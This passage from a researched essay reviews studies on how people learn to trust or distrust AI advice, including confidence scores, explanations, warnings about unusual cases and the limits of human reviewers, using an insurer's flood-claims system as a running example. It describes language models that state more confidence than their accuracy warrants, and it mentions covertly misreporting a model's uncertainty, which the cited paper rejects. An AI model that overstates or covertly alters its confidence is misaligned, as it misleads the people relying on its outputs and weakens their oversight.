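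After each trial, the model updates both numbers in proportion to how surprising the outcome was:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

Here g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so g − v is the surprise. The learning rates α and β can differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose the overconfident AI states 90%, an average participant gives it an 89% chance of being right, and it gets the answer wrong. The surprise is −0.89. With the learning rates Li and Steyvers estimated for errors in that version (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, the participant gives it an 82% chance of being right.

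By the end of the overconfident version, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. A participant with those values believes the AI only when it states a confidence above about 66%, up from about 30% at the start. The cutoff had therefore moved most of the way to the best value of about 75%.

The reversed version was much harder. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they were right on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials. By this measure, 44% failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other versions. Non-learners ended with a slope near 0, so they had stopped taking the AI's confidence at face value but had not learned to reverse it. They adjusted their baseline trust about as fast as learners did, but learners adjusted the slope about 30 times as fast after the AI's errors.

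An examiner could make the same mistake with the insurer's system. If it misclassifies flood claims as burst pipes, and its confidence is highest on the claims it gets wrong, she might conclude only that it is a bit less accurate in general. She would then miss the more useful lesson that she should distrust it when its confidence is highest.

Participants in this experiment had an easier job than an examiner does, because they learned the right answer within seconds and the meaning of the AI's confidence never changed. But they couldn't check the AI's answers themselves, as an examiner can by opening the file.

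### When stated beliefs don't move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked people directly how accurate they thought an AI was. Their 240 participants used the same AI to find grammatical errors, plan trips and answer questions about images, with ten trials of each. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw whether the AI was right. They then estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

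Participants who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to let it answer. They revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Beta–Bernoulli updating. The answers meant to measure how firmly participants held their initial beliefs were often unusable, so the researchers had to make assumptions in those cases. Different assumptions gave similar results.

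Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of belief reports did not change after feedback. The updating slope, which compares actual changes with ideal ones and would be 1 for an ideal learner, was 0.49 overall and 0.95 among the reports that changed.

Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people ignore most feedback and update almost perfectly on the rest, because a report can stay the same while the belief behind it changes. Suppose an ideal learner's confidence rises from 70% to 80% in five steps of 2 points, but she rounds to the nearest ten when she reports it. Her reports are 70, 70, 70, 80, 80 and 80. Four of the five reported changes are zero, although her belief changed every time. The other is 10 points, five times the actual change in her belief, so looking only at reports that changed would make her seem to overreact.

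Rounding probably doesn't explain the overall slope of 0.49, though. In the example, the reports rise by 10 points in total, as they should, so rounding only bunches the changes together. If it doesn't explain the slope, participants must have either underreacted or left the slider where it was to save effort. The reports alone are not enough to tell which.

Some participants never moved the slider in all 30 trials, even though the feedback surprised them about as much as it surprised everyone else. Their stated beliefs were on average 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while the average gap for other participants fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. But anyone who never moves the slider will appear to have learned nothing, even if they did learn, so their choices would be better evidence. If a participant keeps reporting 70% but stops letting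 the AI answer after a run of errors, she has probably changed her mind.

In general, participants were more likely to change their reports after larger surprises. They also changed them more often at the beginning of a task, on about 37% of the first three trials and around 30% of later ones.

### Carrying an opinion into a new task

In the original experiment, people also carried over some of their confidence when they started using a familiar system for a new task. If their confidence at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their confidence at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated, so by their standard confidence should have reset completely.

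That standard seems too strict. Participants were using what appeared to be one system, and they couldn't know that its accuracy on one task was no guide to its accuracy on the others. Carrying an opinion over from one task to the next was actually misleading here, because each participant encountered all three accuracy levels once. After the 90% task, the average accuracy of the remaining two was 45%, and after the 30% task it was 75%. Someone who had used many real systems might reasonably have expected high accuracy on one task to predict high accuracy on the others.

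The insurer needs to know whether people carry over more confidence between similar tasks, such as burst-pipe and flood claims, than between different ones. This experiment can't show whether they do, because its three tasks were all very different.

### Cases unlike the training data

Participants could easily see when they had moved from grammar to travel planning, but it can be much harder to notice that a new case differs from the ones a system learned from. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2021 experiments with an older kind of AI that makes a single narrow prediction. In two datasets about reoffending, people agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on cases unfamiliar to the AI than on familiar ones. In one dataset, they were also consistently less likely to agree with its wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases. In the other, this was true only in some versions of the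 experiment.

Even participants who never saw the AI's predictions agreed with it less often on unfamiliar cases. The simpler explanation for the drop is therefore that people and the AI tended to reach different answers on these cases, although participants who saw the predictions could also have noticed that the AI was less reliable. In the second dataset, agreement clearly fell in only one of the three versions that displayed the AI's predictions.

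The pattern reversed when people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. They agreed with the AI slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, by less than 4 points, mostly because they overruled fewer of its correct answers. The unfamiliar biographies were shorter, and Liu and colleagues suggest that participants turned to the AI because they had too little text to be confident in their own answers. If so, people relied on the AI more when they found a case harder. Doing so worked well here, but it could go badly wrong when the case is also hard for the AI.

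People with AI help did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of these tasks, even on unfamiliar cases, though the gap was smaller there.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a real system whose users weren't told that it had gone wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

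A software fault then fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether a case needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they followed its recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that staff used their experience and outside information to take up cases with low scores.

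Staff didn't have to know about the fault to do this. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score often conflicted with what they knew. This is evidence of discrimination, because they could tell some bad scores from good ones, but it doesn't show that they lowered their confidence in the tool as a whole. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that following a score differed from trusting it in this job. Staff might accept that a family was high-risk but decide against an investigation because another one had just finished.

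The researchers could not assign wrong scores at random, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways that made staff less likely to follow the tool. The tool was also simpler than current AI systems, and its advice was a number that staff could compare with the file. Someone checking a long report from an AI agent may have nothing like that file to compare it with.

People don't always use what they know. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that people accepted wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right alone, even when they knew a lot about machine learning or had information that the system wasn't confident. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low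 ones for violent offences.

### Judging a system without feedback

If nobody tells people whether a system was right, they can compare its answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had 301 people predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. On each of the first 20 questions, people gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Lu and Yin chose questions on which most people had been confident in an earlier test. The model was right on 70% of these questions in every group, but it agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group.

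People whose model had agreed with them more often thought it was more accurate. They also followed it more on ten harder questions, where all three groups saw the same predictions. They did this whether the model was right or wrong, so their extra trust did not help them tell good predictions from bad.

The model that agreed least with the majority may have been the most useful, but people took its disagreement as a sign that it was unreliable. On the first 20 questions, most people gave a confident wrong answer to six. The model that always agreed with the majority got all six wrong, while the one that agreed 40% of the time got all six right and made mistakes on other questions.

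Agreement can still be a useful cue when a person is usually right and the system makes different mistakes. If an examiner is right on 90% of claims and the system's errors are unrelated to hers, a drop in the system's accuracy from 95% to 80% will lower their rate of agreement from 86% to 74%. She could notice that they agree less often without learning the outcome of any claim.

Agreement between a person and an automated system is an unreliable sign of accuracy when both make the same mistakes. Suppose Anna, a claims assessor, and the system are each right on 80% of flood claims. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of the claims. If both misjudge silt damage in the same way, they could agree on all of them, although neither is any more accurate. Shared errors seem most likely on a new kind of claim, because Anna and the system learned from the same kinds of claims.

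Even a little information about accuracy can replace this cue. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 questions that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, reliance depended on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) similarly found that both stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust. But if the insurer announces that the system's overall accuracy was 95% last year, examiners may stop paying attention to disagreements on flood claims that would have warned them of a change.

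### Relying on agents in unfamiliar territory

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they check the work of AI agents. Some trusted the agent when they were working with something new to them. One said that if they had never used a code library, they would usually have to trust the model's account of it. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

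In unfamiliar territory, it can be reasonable to rely on a system more while being less confident in it, because people are also worse at doing or checking the work themselves. A developer who doesn't know Go would probably write worse Go than the agent and catch fewer of its mistakes. Checking a flood claim is worthwhile for a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, but one who catches only 20% saves an average of 0.8 per check, less than the check's cost of 1. Finding someone who can judge the work would usually be better still.

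If someone barely knows a programming language, seeing no problems in a piece of code is weak evidence that the code is fine, because bad code might look much the same to them. It would be a mistake for them to become more confident on that basis.

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if their reports were similar. This has the same weakness as comparing the agent's answers with one's own. Two agents that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, and the developer cannot distinguish shared mistakes from independent correct answers. Others judged the code by whether the agent's plan had looked good or whether the code passed its tests. Tests give evidence about outcomes, but only for situations someone thought to test.

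Developers checked code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line for serious projects that other people's work relied on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe agents that are now outdated. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how often they lead to mistakes.

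### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

Many people believe that we lose trust in a machine quickly and regain it slowly. The best-known evidence comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues cite work in which a few visible errors reduced people's trust in an algorithm by more than Bayesian updating would justify, and people then abandoned algorithms that were better than the alternative. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion when people forecast things like sales or students' grades. Even the best forecaster sometimes gets these wrong, so people who give up on an algorithm after an error may be expecting accuracy that no forecaster could achieve.

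An error should often reduce confidence by more than a success increases it. An examiner whose 95% confidence is based on 20 cases should drop to 90.5% after one more error, and would then need 19 right decisions in a row to return to 95%. The error has a larger effect because she already expected the system to be right, so an error surprises her much more than a success. For someone who is only 20% confident, one success should raise confidence four times as much as one error lowers it.

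To test whether people are especially sensitive to errors, researchers have to compare reactions to equally surprising errors and successes. Li and Steyvers' model allows this comparison because it multiplies each learning rate by how surprising the outcome was. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for participants' baseline trust was higher after errors (0.46) than after successes (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it was much higher after successes (0.51) than after errors (0.14), and with the standard AI the two rates were closer. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learned most from the outcomes that best revealed how the AI's confidence was misleading.

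Participants also learned to trust the underconfident AI about as well as they learned to doubt the overconfident one, with final accuracies of 88% and 87% respectively. If anything, they ended closer to the ideal cutoff of 25% with the underconfident AI, at about 29%. They had started out inclined to believe the AI, so they needed to adjust less.

The belief reports offer weak evidence that people respond differently to an AI's successes and failures. For surprises of the same size, people were somewhat less likely to change their report after the AI was right than after it was wrong. Biswas and colleagues point out that this might reflect special sensitivity to errors, but it could also be that people who were already close to 100% had little room to move up. They also fitted 18 models to each participant's reports. Of the models that allowed reports to change, the one that most often fitted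 best was one in which people respond differently to successes and failures. But when they tested the method on reports simulated from that model, it identified the model correctly only 40% of the time.

Neither experiment tests how trust recovers, because the AI never got worse and then better within a task. Participants also saw how the AI did on every trial, even when they chose not to use it. At work, someone who stops using a system may see very few of its later successes. Her confidence could stay low for years, even if she would weigh successes and errors equally. This may explain some of the slow recovery that people attribute to broken trust. If so, showing her the system's recent results would help more than reassuring her.

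The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that people lose trust faster than they gain it. People often lose trust faster when their confidence is high, but an ideal learner would too.

### Anna and the careful reasoner

Suppose that after the flood Anna updates half as far as she should, like the people in these experiments. If she learns every outcome and counts all 1,000 earlier claims as evidence, she would need about 200 flood claims before she thought checking was worthwhile, compared with 91 if she updated fully. A careful reasoner who tested for a fall in accuracy would need about 16.

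The weight she gives the old record matters even more than how far she updates. If she gives it only as much weight as 18 cases, a single error should lower her confidence from 95% to 90%. If she updates half as far, her confidence would drop to 92.5%, which is still below the 93.75% threshold for checking to be worthwhile. She would start checking after the first error on a flood claim, which comes on the fifth claim on average. But she would react the same way to a single error in an ordinary week, when the system was no worse than usual. People who update too little can therefore still overreact to a single error if they also give too little weight to their past experience.

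In both cases, Anna waits for an error. The careful reasoner starts checking at the first flood claim, because the system has rarely handled that kind of claim. People in these studies did not reliably treat unfamiliarity as a warning. Some carried their opinion of an AI into an unrelated task, and others relied on AI more when they knew less themselves.

Anna can read the file, an advantage most of the participants lacked. Like the hotline staff, she might notice that a decision conflicts with the photographs or the family's account, even if she still thinks the system is 95% accurate. But this helps only with the claims she opens.

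## Confidence scores, explanations and warnings

At 500 claims an hour, Anna can open only a few. The insurer could help her choose which ones by adding information to her screen, such as a score for how likely each decision is to be right, the reasons for the decision, or a warning that the claim is unusual. These aids are useful if they separate the system's good decisions from its bad ones. After conditions change, some of them stop doing this but look the same as before.

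### How a calibrated score goes wrong

A confidence score is a system's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that, for example, 90% of the decisions scored at 90% are right. Developers can calibrate a system's raw scores by comparing them with the outcomes of past cases and adjusting them to fit. The adjusted score shows how often the system was right on past cases that it treated as similar to the new one.

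Suppose the insurer's system gives each decision one of three scores, all of them well calibrated before the flood.

| Score | Ordinary claims | Right | Flood claims | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 784 (98%) | 700 | 588 (84%) |
| 85% | 160 | 136 (85%) | 200 | 146 (73%) |
| 75% | 40 | 30 (75%) | 100 | 66 (66%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

On flood claims, accuracy is 15 points lower, but the average confidence score drops only from 95% to 93%. The system has had few examples of silt damage and many of burst pipes, so it may classify a wet floor and a ruined sofa as burst pipe damage. That error would cause both the wrong decision and the high score.

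If the insurer sends every claim that scores below 93.75% to an examiner, examiners will get 200 of every 1,000 ordinary claims, including 34 of the 50 errors. They will get 300 of every 1,000 flood claims, but only 88 of the 200 errors. The other 112 errors will go out unchecked with a score of 98%. A manager who sees more claims reaching the examiners might conclude that the safeguard is working.

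The insurer could correct the scores by auditing flood claims and relabelling 98% as 84%, 85% as 73% and 75% as 66%. All three would then be below the threshold, so examiners would check every flood claim. But this requires knowing the outcomes of flood claims, which nobody knows in the first days after the flood.

### Language models on unfamiliar material

Language models can state their confidence as a number when asked. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. One explanation is that confidence is only loosely related to difficulty, so accuracy falls further than confidence as questions get harder.

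To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Across the whole task, models that reason through a problem before answering had an average confidence much closer to their score (53.5% and 54.2%) than the other models did (66.5% and 52.8%).

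The best models can also give suitably low confidence on some questions they have no way of answering. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On those questions, the best models usually gave a confidence of about 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and were right somewhat more often than that.

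ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored the models by the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where an outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The measure also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure test of calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25.

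A question about a kiosk in Madrid is easy to recognise as unanswerable, whereas silt damage can pass for something familiar. Studies that move a confidence method to new material are closer to the flood, and their results are mixed:

- *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that add-on tools for estimating a model's confidence could improve calibration on familiar material, but the gains did not reliably carry over to computer code and factual questions.
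- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested several versions of a method. One was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the model's unadjusted probabilities when the researchers moved it between sets of maths problems. Another version held up better.
- *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths and improved their calibration on other subjects too, though noticeable errors remained.

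Companies have since released stronger models than the ones in these studies, and the newer models' stated confidence may be better. An insurer still couldn't assume a score that works on burst pipes will also work on silt. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks don't measure calibration or performance under distribution shift well enough.

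### What people do with a score

People respond strongly to a stated level of confidence, whether or not it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20. On 8 puzzles the label was calibrated, meaning high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. On 7 it was the reverse, and on 5 it was medium.

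Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first answer and the final one when the AI's confidence labels were calibrated, but by only 2 points when they were miscalibrated. Much of the harm came from participants failing to use correct advice. When the AI was right but its label showed low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected the advice far more often than they accepted it. When the label showed high confidence, they accepted the correct advice more often than not.

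These figures compare two extremes, because the "calibrated" labels in this experiment always identified the right advice and the "miscalibrated" ones were always wrong. The insurer's scores after the flood are in between, because they are too high but still rank the claims correctly. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the puzzles themselves may account for some of the difference.

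*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the confidence was calibrated, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the mismatch.

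In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after every practice task and a summary of the AI's performance at the end of practice. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also trusted its answers less, although it was still right 70% of the time. Those with an overconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Overall, the results of people with a miscalibrated AI did not significantly improve.

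Participants only needed to subtract 10 points, on average, from the overconfident AI's scores, but many seem to have taken the disclosure as a reason to doubt the AI in general. Participants received the disclosure and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered trust. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct a misleading score through practice, but their participants had 50 trials and saw the answer immediately after each one.

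A high score can also make people work less. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This saves time if the score is accurate, but after the flood it would lead examiners to look less closely at the 112 errors that score 98%.

### When a miscalibrated score helps

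Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, present evidence that people can make better decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is, even if its original scores were calibrated. This makes sense if people give advice too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues also found, because the exaggeration partly corrects for this. But the right amount of exaggeration depends on how good the advice is. If an insurer raised its scores to suit ordinary claims, it would also raise the scores on flood claims, which were already too high.

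*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found a benefit from the opposite error, underconfidence. In this experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer. They trained with the right answers, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's classification.

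Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell by about a third. Novices began by giving more extreme probabilities than their skill justified, and the cautious AI gave them a more suitable example to copy. This group seems to have become less certain in general, without learning which cells they could be more certain about. Their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart improved no more than the other groups' did.

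The experiment measured people's confidence in their own judgments after the AI was no longer available, so it doesn't show that a miscalibrated score helps anyone decide when to rely on a system. The paper rejects covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It recommends keeping the accurate probability available and clearly labelling any version altered for teaching. A bigger worry for the insurer is that examiners may copy a system's general level of certainty when it is too high. If Anna sees 98% confidence on most flood claims, she may become surer of her own first impressions of silt damage.

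### Explanations and known limits

An explanation shows which facts led to a decision, so a person can judge whether they are good reasons. This can reveal a problem that a confidence score would not. For example, a system might refuse a leak claim with 98% confidence because the plumbing company involved once inflated its bills. An examiner who knew that the company had since changed owners would see from the explanation that this reason may no longer apply.

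This works only if the examiner can tell that the reason is bad. If the system mistakes silt damage for damage from a burst pipe, its explanation might highlight the wet floor and the ruined sofa, which are sensible reasons to pay a burst-pipe claim. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, interactive explanations made people feel that the AI's help was more useful but improved their performance little, and may have reinforced their existing biases. The experiments included cases unlike the training data, where one might expect explanations to help most.

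Developers can also tell people in advance where a system is weak. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, after giving each person one of five introductions. One introduction warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. This warning slightly changed participants' ratings of individual assessments compared with the least informative introduction, but the effect was inconsistent across measures. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions had little effect.

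On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between participants' trust in individual assessments and the AI's actual performance. The set of lesions participants saw explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues take this as evidence that people responded to the quality of the predictions they encountered. However, the set of lesions explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings, so much of the 31% may reflect differences in the AI's performance that were not matched by differences in trust.

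Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the right diagnoses. The study measured trust ratings, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether the warning led people to reject correct advice. A bigger limitation for the insurer is that developers can disclose only the weaknesses they know about. For example, a warning that the system makes more errors on blurred photographs wouldn't prepare Anna for errors caused by silt.

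### Practice at finding faults

Practice at finding an AI's faults might teach a more general skill than a list of them would. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants practiced on eight reviews, where they corrected the AI's explanations, judged whether its advice was right and got immediate feedback. They also judged 10 reviews before the practice and 10 after it, and the AI's advice was correct on 8 in each set.

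The training did not help. Among people who practised, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before practice and 30% afterwards. They also got no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before practice and 61% afterwards.

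He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. The practice may have exaggerated those weaknesses, since the advice was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. Use of correct advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that began with the AI's worst cases. But changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups that practised and a group that did the same eight reviews without feedback, so fatigue may explain part of the decline.

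An insurer that trained examiners on a collection of the system's mistakes would risk the same result. The examiners might learn that the system is often wrong without learning when to expect errors. Including correct decisions in realistic proportions could help, though He and colleagues did not test this.

### Pauses and counter-arguments

Another approach is to interrupt people only when they seem too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave laypeople science questions and doctors diagnostic problems, 30 per person. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer and learned the right one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

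When trust was above 8, some participants saw the AI's advice along with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Showing these reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice at those times by 10–23%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. A combined measure of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice fell by 19–36%, so the drop in wrong advice accepted outweighed any increase in right advice rejected. When trust was below 5, explanations supporting the AI's answer helped people use more of its correct advice.

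Showing supporting explanations or counter-arguments all the time worked less well. When people's trust was high and the AI was overconfident, they did worse with constant counter-arguments than with no intervention. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-arguments less closely when they see them every time.

A simpler intervention made people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. This also made them accept less wrong advice and improved their accuracy on the science questions. At 500 claims an hour, though, a ten-second wait on every claim would add about 83 minutes of waiting per hour. That is more than one full-time examiner could cover, so the insurer could require the wait only on selected claims.

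The insurer would also need to know when examiners are too trusting. Participants rated their trust after every problem. When the researchers tried to infer trust from earlier answers and outcomes instead, their best estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings. Trust above 8 also isn't necessarily too high. The system is right on 99% of window claims, so interrupting Anna on those would mostly waste her time or lead her to abandon good decisions.

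### Warnings about unusual cases

To warn about an unusual case, the software checks whether the facts of the case resemble those in the training data, whereas a confidence score estimates whether the decision is right. The skin-lesion tool used by Ventura and colleagues displayed both kinds of information. In one case, its melanoma score was 98 out of 100, but its reliability score, which measured how closely the image resembled the training data, was 11. An examiner who saw similar scores on a flood claim would have a reason to open it despite the high confidence.

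People seem to need reminding when a case is unusual. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more on cases unlike its training data, even though it was less accurate on them. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, people would adjust the predictions more on unusual cases, but participants who saw both usual and unusual cases adjusted them too similarly. Their answers were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

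The researchers then added a warning when the facts of a case were unusual for the training data. This brought people's answers 35% closer to the best prediction on average. An "endorsement" that marked typical cases brought them 28% closer, and using both brought them 49% closer. *Warnings and Endorsements* also reports that the messages still helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data. The measure counts adjusting too much as well as too little, so these gains already account for any good predictions that people made worse.

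The effect of a warning depends on what people do next. Suppose the system gets 200 of 1,000 flood claims wrong. If a warning leads examiners to check every claim, and they catch 80% of the errors but wrongly reverse 2% of the correct decisions, 56 errors remain. If they instead ignore the system and rely on a quick judgment that is right 70% of the time, there will be 300 errors. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes sending unusual cases to people automatically. Because the system may still do better than a person on some of these cases, especially those not too far from its training data, the paper suggests adjusting the detector that flags them, using a small set of cases from actual use.

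### Which aids could reveal an unforeseen shift

An aid can reveal an unforeseen change only if it uses information that the system's mistake hasn't distorted. For the insurer, a new kind of damage and a new legal rule would test an aid in very different ways.

| Aid | Where its information comes from | Silt damage that the system misreads | A court ruling that changes what the insurer owes for slow leaks |
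|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The system's own reading of the claim | Often stays high | Stays high |
| Explanation | The system's reading, judged by the examiner | Helps if the reasons look wrong | Helps if she knows about the ruling |
| List of known limits | Earlier tests | Helps only if someone tested similar claims | No help |
| Pause | The examiner's own knowledge | Helps if she can see the mistake in the file | Helps if she knows about the ruling |
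| Warning about unusual cases | A comparison with the training data | Helps if the recorded facts look unusual | No help |

A counter-argument generated by the same system belongs in the same category as its confidence score. A system that mistakes silt for a burst pipe may generate a counter-argument about the pipe's age that leaves out the river. That counter-argument may still prompt Anna to open the file, in which case it works much like a pause.

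The warning is the best of these aids for the flood because the software can detect that a claim is unlike the old ones without anyone having predicted silt damage. But it can use only the facts it receives. If the claim form has boxes for "water damage" and "ground floor" but none for the source of the water, a flood claim may look ordinary. The insurer could also compare whole days of claims, since 300 families with wet ground floors on the same few streets in one night would stand out even if each form looked normal.

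Neither comparison would detect the court ruling, because the ruling doesn't change the incoming claims. An endorsement would make matters worse by marking claims for slow leaks as typical just when the system had begun to decide them wrongly.

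## Whether human oversight holds when conditions change

A warning can lead Anna to the right claim, but she still has to do something about it. Organisations that automate decisions often say this is safe because a person remains in charge. In full, the argument is:

1. When the system starts to fail, the person in charge notices.
2. The person has time to act before the harm happens.
3. The person still has the skill to correct the system.
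4. The person has the power to intervene and a reason to use it.
5. So the person will prevent most of the harm.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time. After a flood, they are also likely to fail together, because the flood fills the reviewers' queue with claims that have hard-to-see errors and that few reviewers know how to judge.

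### Noticing the failure

People often miss single errors, as Anthropic's testers did when most of them approved a clearly dangerous command. They are also slow to notice a general decline, even at an insurer that audits one decision in ten.

Overseers may do better when they have information of their own. Staff at the child-welfare hotline, who had heard the calls, followed the risk tool less often when its score was wrong. But Anna has such information only about the claims she opens.

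Another reply is that she doesn't have to notice anything if the software flags cases for her when its confidence is low. This works for failures the software can detect, such as a blurred photograph, but not when it labels silt as a burst pipe with high confidence. Each flagged case also takes some of a reviewer's time, so meeting the first premise this way makes the second harder to meet.

### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

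Suppose the insurer has five reviewers who each clear 12 claims an hour, or 60 in all. The system handles 500 claims an hour and escalates 10% of them, passing 50 to the reviewers to decide. The reviewers keep up, with room for another 10. Then the flood doubles the escalation rate, and 100 claims an hour reach the reviewers. They still clear 60, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour.

By the end of an eight-hour day, 320 claims are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than five working hours for a reviewer. Even if escalation fell back to 50 claims an hour the next morning, the queue would shrink by only 10 claims an hour, and the reviewers would need four working days to clear it.

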